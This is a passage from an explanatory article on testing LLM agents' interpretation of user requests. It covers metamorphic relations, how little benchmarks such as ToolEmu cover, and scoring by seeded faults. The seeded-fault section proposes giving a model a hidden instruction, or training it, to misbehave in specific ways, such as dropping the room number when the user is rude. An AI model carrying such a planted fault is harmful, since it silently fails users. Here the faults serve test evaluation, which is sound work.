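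They did check whether the rewordings were realistic by measuring their *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The rewordings had low perplexity, close to that of the seed tasks and far below that of typical jailbreak prompts. This shows that they read like ordinary English, but it can't show that they preserve the intent, because "Book me something more comfortable" also reads like ordinary English.

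A better check would show people the highest- and lowest-ranked rewordings, without the original intent, and ask them to fill in the tool's parameters. If people recovered 10 a.m. equally often from both groups, that would suggest the high-ranked rewordings expose weaknesses in the agent. If they did much worse on the requests that were hardest for the small model, part of INTENTEST's advantage over the baseline would come from false alarms. Stored strategies could make the problem worse, because a vague wording that produces a false alarm counts as a success and becomes a template for later tests.

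### How little existing benchmarks cover

Feng and colleagues also used their classes to measure two existing benchmarks for agents, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu. They had GPT-4o convert each test into tool parameters and counted the classes that at least one test reached. These are some of the results, converted from percentages into counts:

| Tool function | Benchmark | Tests | Valid classes reached | Invalid | Underspecified | Total |
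|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Agent-SafetyBench | 60 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 35 |
| Type text into a search box | Agent-SafetyBench | 100 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Grant guest access | ToolEmu | 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 19 |
| Transfer funds | ToolEmu | 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 15 |

The 60 email tests covered 4 of 35 classes, or 11%. The researchers report 22.6% because they average the three categories, which gives the two underspecified classes as much weight as the 18 valid ones. A hundred tests of the search box covered one class. ToolEmu contained no invalid requests, so a perfect score on it wouldn't show whether an agent refuses requests for access that the lock can't provide.

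These benchmarks were built to test other things, mainly safety, so their low coverage here isn't a flaw. The percentages also depend on how finely GPT-4o divided the parameters, and the researchers had told it to avoid creating too many classes. Another model might have produced 20 or 60 classes for sending an email.

Even tests that covered every class of every parameter could miss combinations of them. For example, "give Tom permanent access" and "give Tom access until Friday" are both valid, but "give Tom permanent access until Friday" contradicts itself, and the tests might never combine the two. A list of classes also can't describe a good email. A program can check the format of the recipient's address, but the text of the message can be anything, and it expresses most of the user's intent.

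### Choosing relations

After choosing the requests, a tester must decide which relations to apply. For conventional programs, a few diverse relations can detect faults about as well as a test oracle, as Liu, Kuo and colleagues found in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014).

Even several metamorphic relations used together may miss many of a language model's errors. In the LLMorph study, a single relation missed about 73% of wrong answers on average. Six such relations together would miss about 15% (0.73⁶) if their misses were independent, and 73% if they all missed the same errors. The true figure is probably well above 15%, because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

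False alarms also accumulate as relations are added. They made up roughly 7% of all LLMorph tests, so six independent relations would raise at least one false alarm on about 35% of inputs. For open-ended requests, nobody can measure how close a set of relations comes to a full oracle, because that comparison needs the oracle that the tester lacks.

Diversity should help testers find faults, if they can measure it. Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013), in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities*, found that relations detected more faults when the source and follow-up inputs made a program execute differently. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MUT Model*, propose a metric for the diversity of a whole set of relations. The 2013 paper's measure doesn't transfer directly to language models, which run much the same code every time. Comparing internal activations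 might work instead, but the results on neuron coverage are not encouraging.

Other researchers choose relations by their results. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Hyun and colleagues that used a search algorithm to find the most productive transformations for language models. Altering the appearance of characters and replacing words with synonyms that fit the context both exposed failures across many tasks. The survey also describes a study in which Giramata and colleagues tested for bias and found failures sooner when they ordered relations by sentence diversity than when they ordered them randomly.

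For tests of intent, choosing the relations with the most violations is risky. A transformation that often changes what the user wants will produce many violations and so rank highly. Altered characters may also reveal more about how a model reads damaged text than about how it interprets requests. It is safer to check that the relations are valid first, then choose a varied set from those that pass. For the email, one relation could reword the request, another reorder its constraints, a third add an insult and a fourth change the day. These might expose different failures, whereas four paraphrasing methods would probably overlap heavily.

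### Relations proposed by language models

Thinking of relations takes expertise, but language models can suggest candidates with little effort. In an early attempt described by Zheng and colleagues, Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems. Some of its suggestions were correct, including some for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a larger study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed many correct relations, including some that human testers had missed, but they also proposed plausible ones that were incorrect.

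More structured prompts help. One method, SVPrompt-MR, has the model check its own proposals and revise them after feedback from experts. For a program used to design the safety systems of thermal-hydraulic plants, it found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. Calculating a validity rate would also require the number of wrong proposals.

If a program models a physical system, an expert can check a proposed relation against the physics, but there is no comparable theory for user requests. For example, swapping two sentences in a request should not change the reply if they state independent constraints, but it may if one corrects the other, so someone has to decide which requests the relation applies to. Validity rates for conventional programs are therefore weak evidence of how often a proposed relation will preserve a user's intent.

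The model proposing the relations may also have the same blind spots as the model being tested. If both treat "next Friday" as having only one meaning, the proposed relations are unlikely to test for its ambiguity.

### Seeded faults

A more direct way to judge a set of relations is to plant faults and count how many the relations catch. Testers of conventional programs make many copies of a program, each with one deliberate fault, and calculate

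score = copies caught / copies that really behave differently.

*Automatically Generating Metamorphic Relations via Genetic Programming* (2023) uses this score to create relations as well as judge them. Its tool, GenMorph, searches for relations that raise few false alarms and miss few seeded faults in Java methods. It generated effective relations for 18 of 23 methods, though "effective" only required a score above 20%.

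The same could work for intent. A tester could give a model a hidden instruction to misbehave in a particular way, or train the fault into it, and then run the usual tests. Suppose the request is "Tell my team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday. Keep the email under 80 words. Mention room 12." Four altered models might give these results, if the comparison notices differences in the day and the room:

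| Seeded fault | Paraphrase, same order | Last two sentences swapped | Insult added | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the last sentence | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Leaves out the room if the user is rude | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Overlooks "not" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Always mixes up the two days | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Together the relations detect three of the four faults, a score of 75%. Paraphrasing alone detects none, however many paraphrases the tester writes. Detecting the remaining fault requires a checker for the day.

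The tester should first confirm with a checker that each altered model misbehaves, since a model may disregard the hidden instruction. The tester should also run the unaltered model through the same tests to measure how often the relations raise false alarms. It also makes sense to include faults that occur only some of the time, as most real ones do. If a fault shows up in 20% of cases, ten relevant tests would miss it about 11% of the time, even if the relation is ideal for finding it.

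Studies of language models have mostly relied on natural errors rather than seeded faults, as Wang and Zhu did with programs and Lin and colleagues did with database queries. Natural errors are realistic, but finding them requires an answer key. Jiang and Zhai came closer to a seeded fault with the small model that learned to take its answers from a list of names. But that was one shortcut in one kind of logic problem, and it doesn't provide a score for a set of relations on users' requests.

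A high score would still depend on which faults the tester thought to plant. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, points out that a test can reach every branch of a program and catch the planted faults while leaving important behaviour unchecked. Real complaints are a good source of faults to plant. For example, the email assistant that wrote to a made-up address suggests a fault few testers would have invented, in which the model starts a new email whenever the user asks it to reply.
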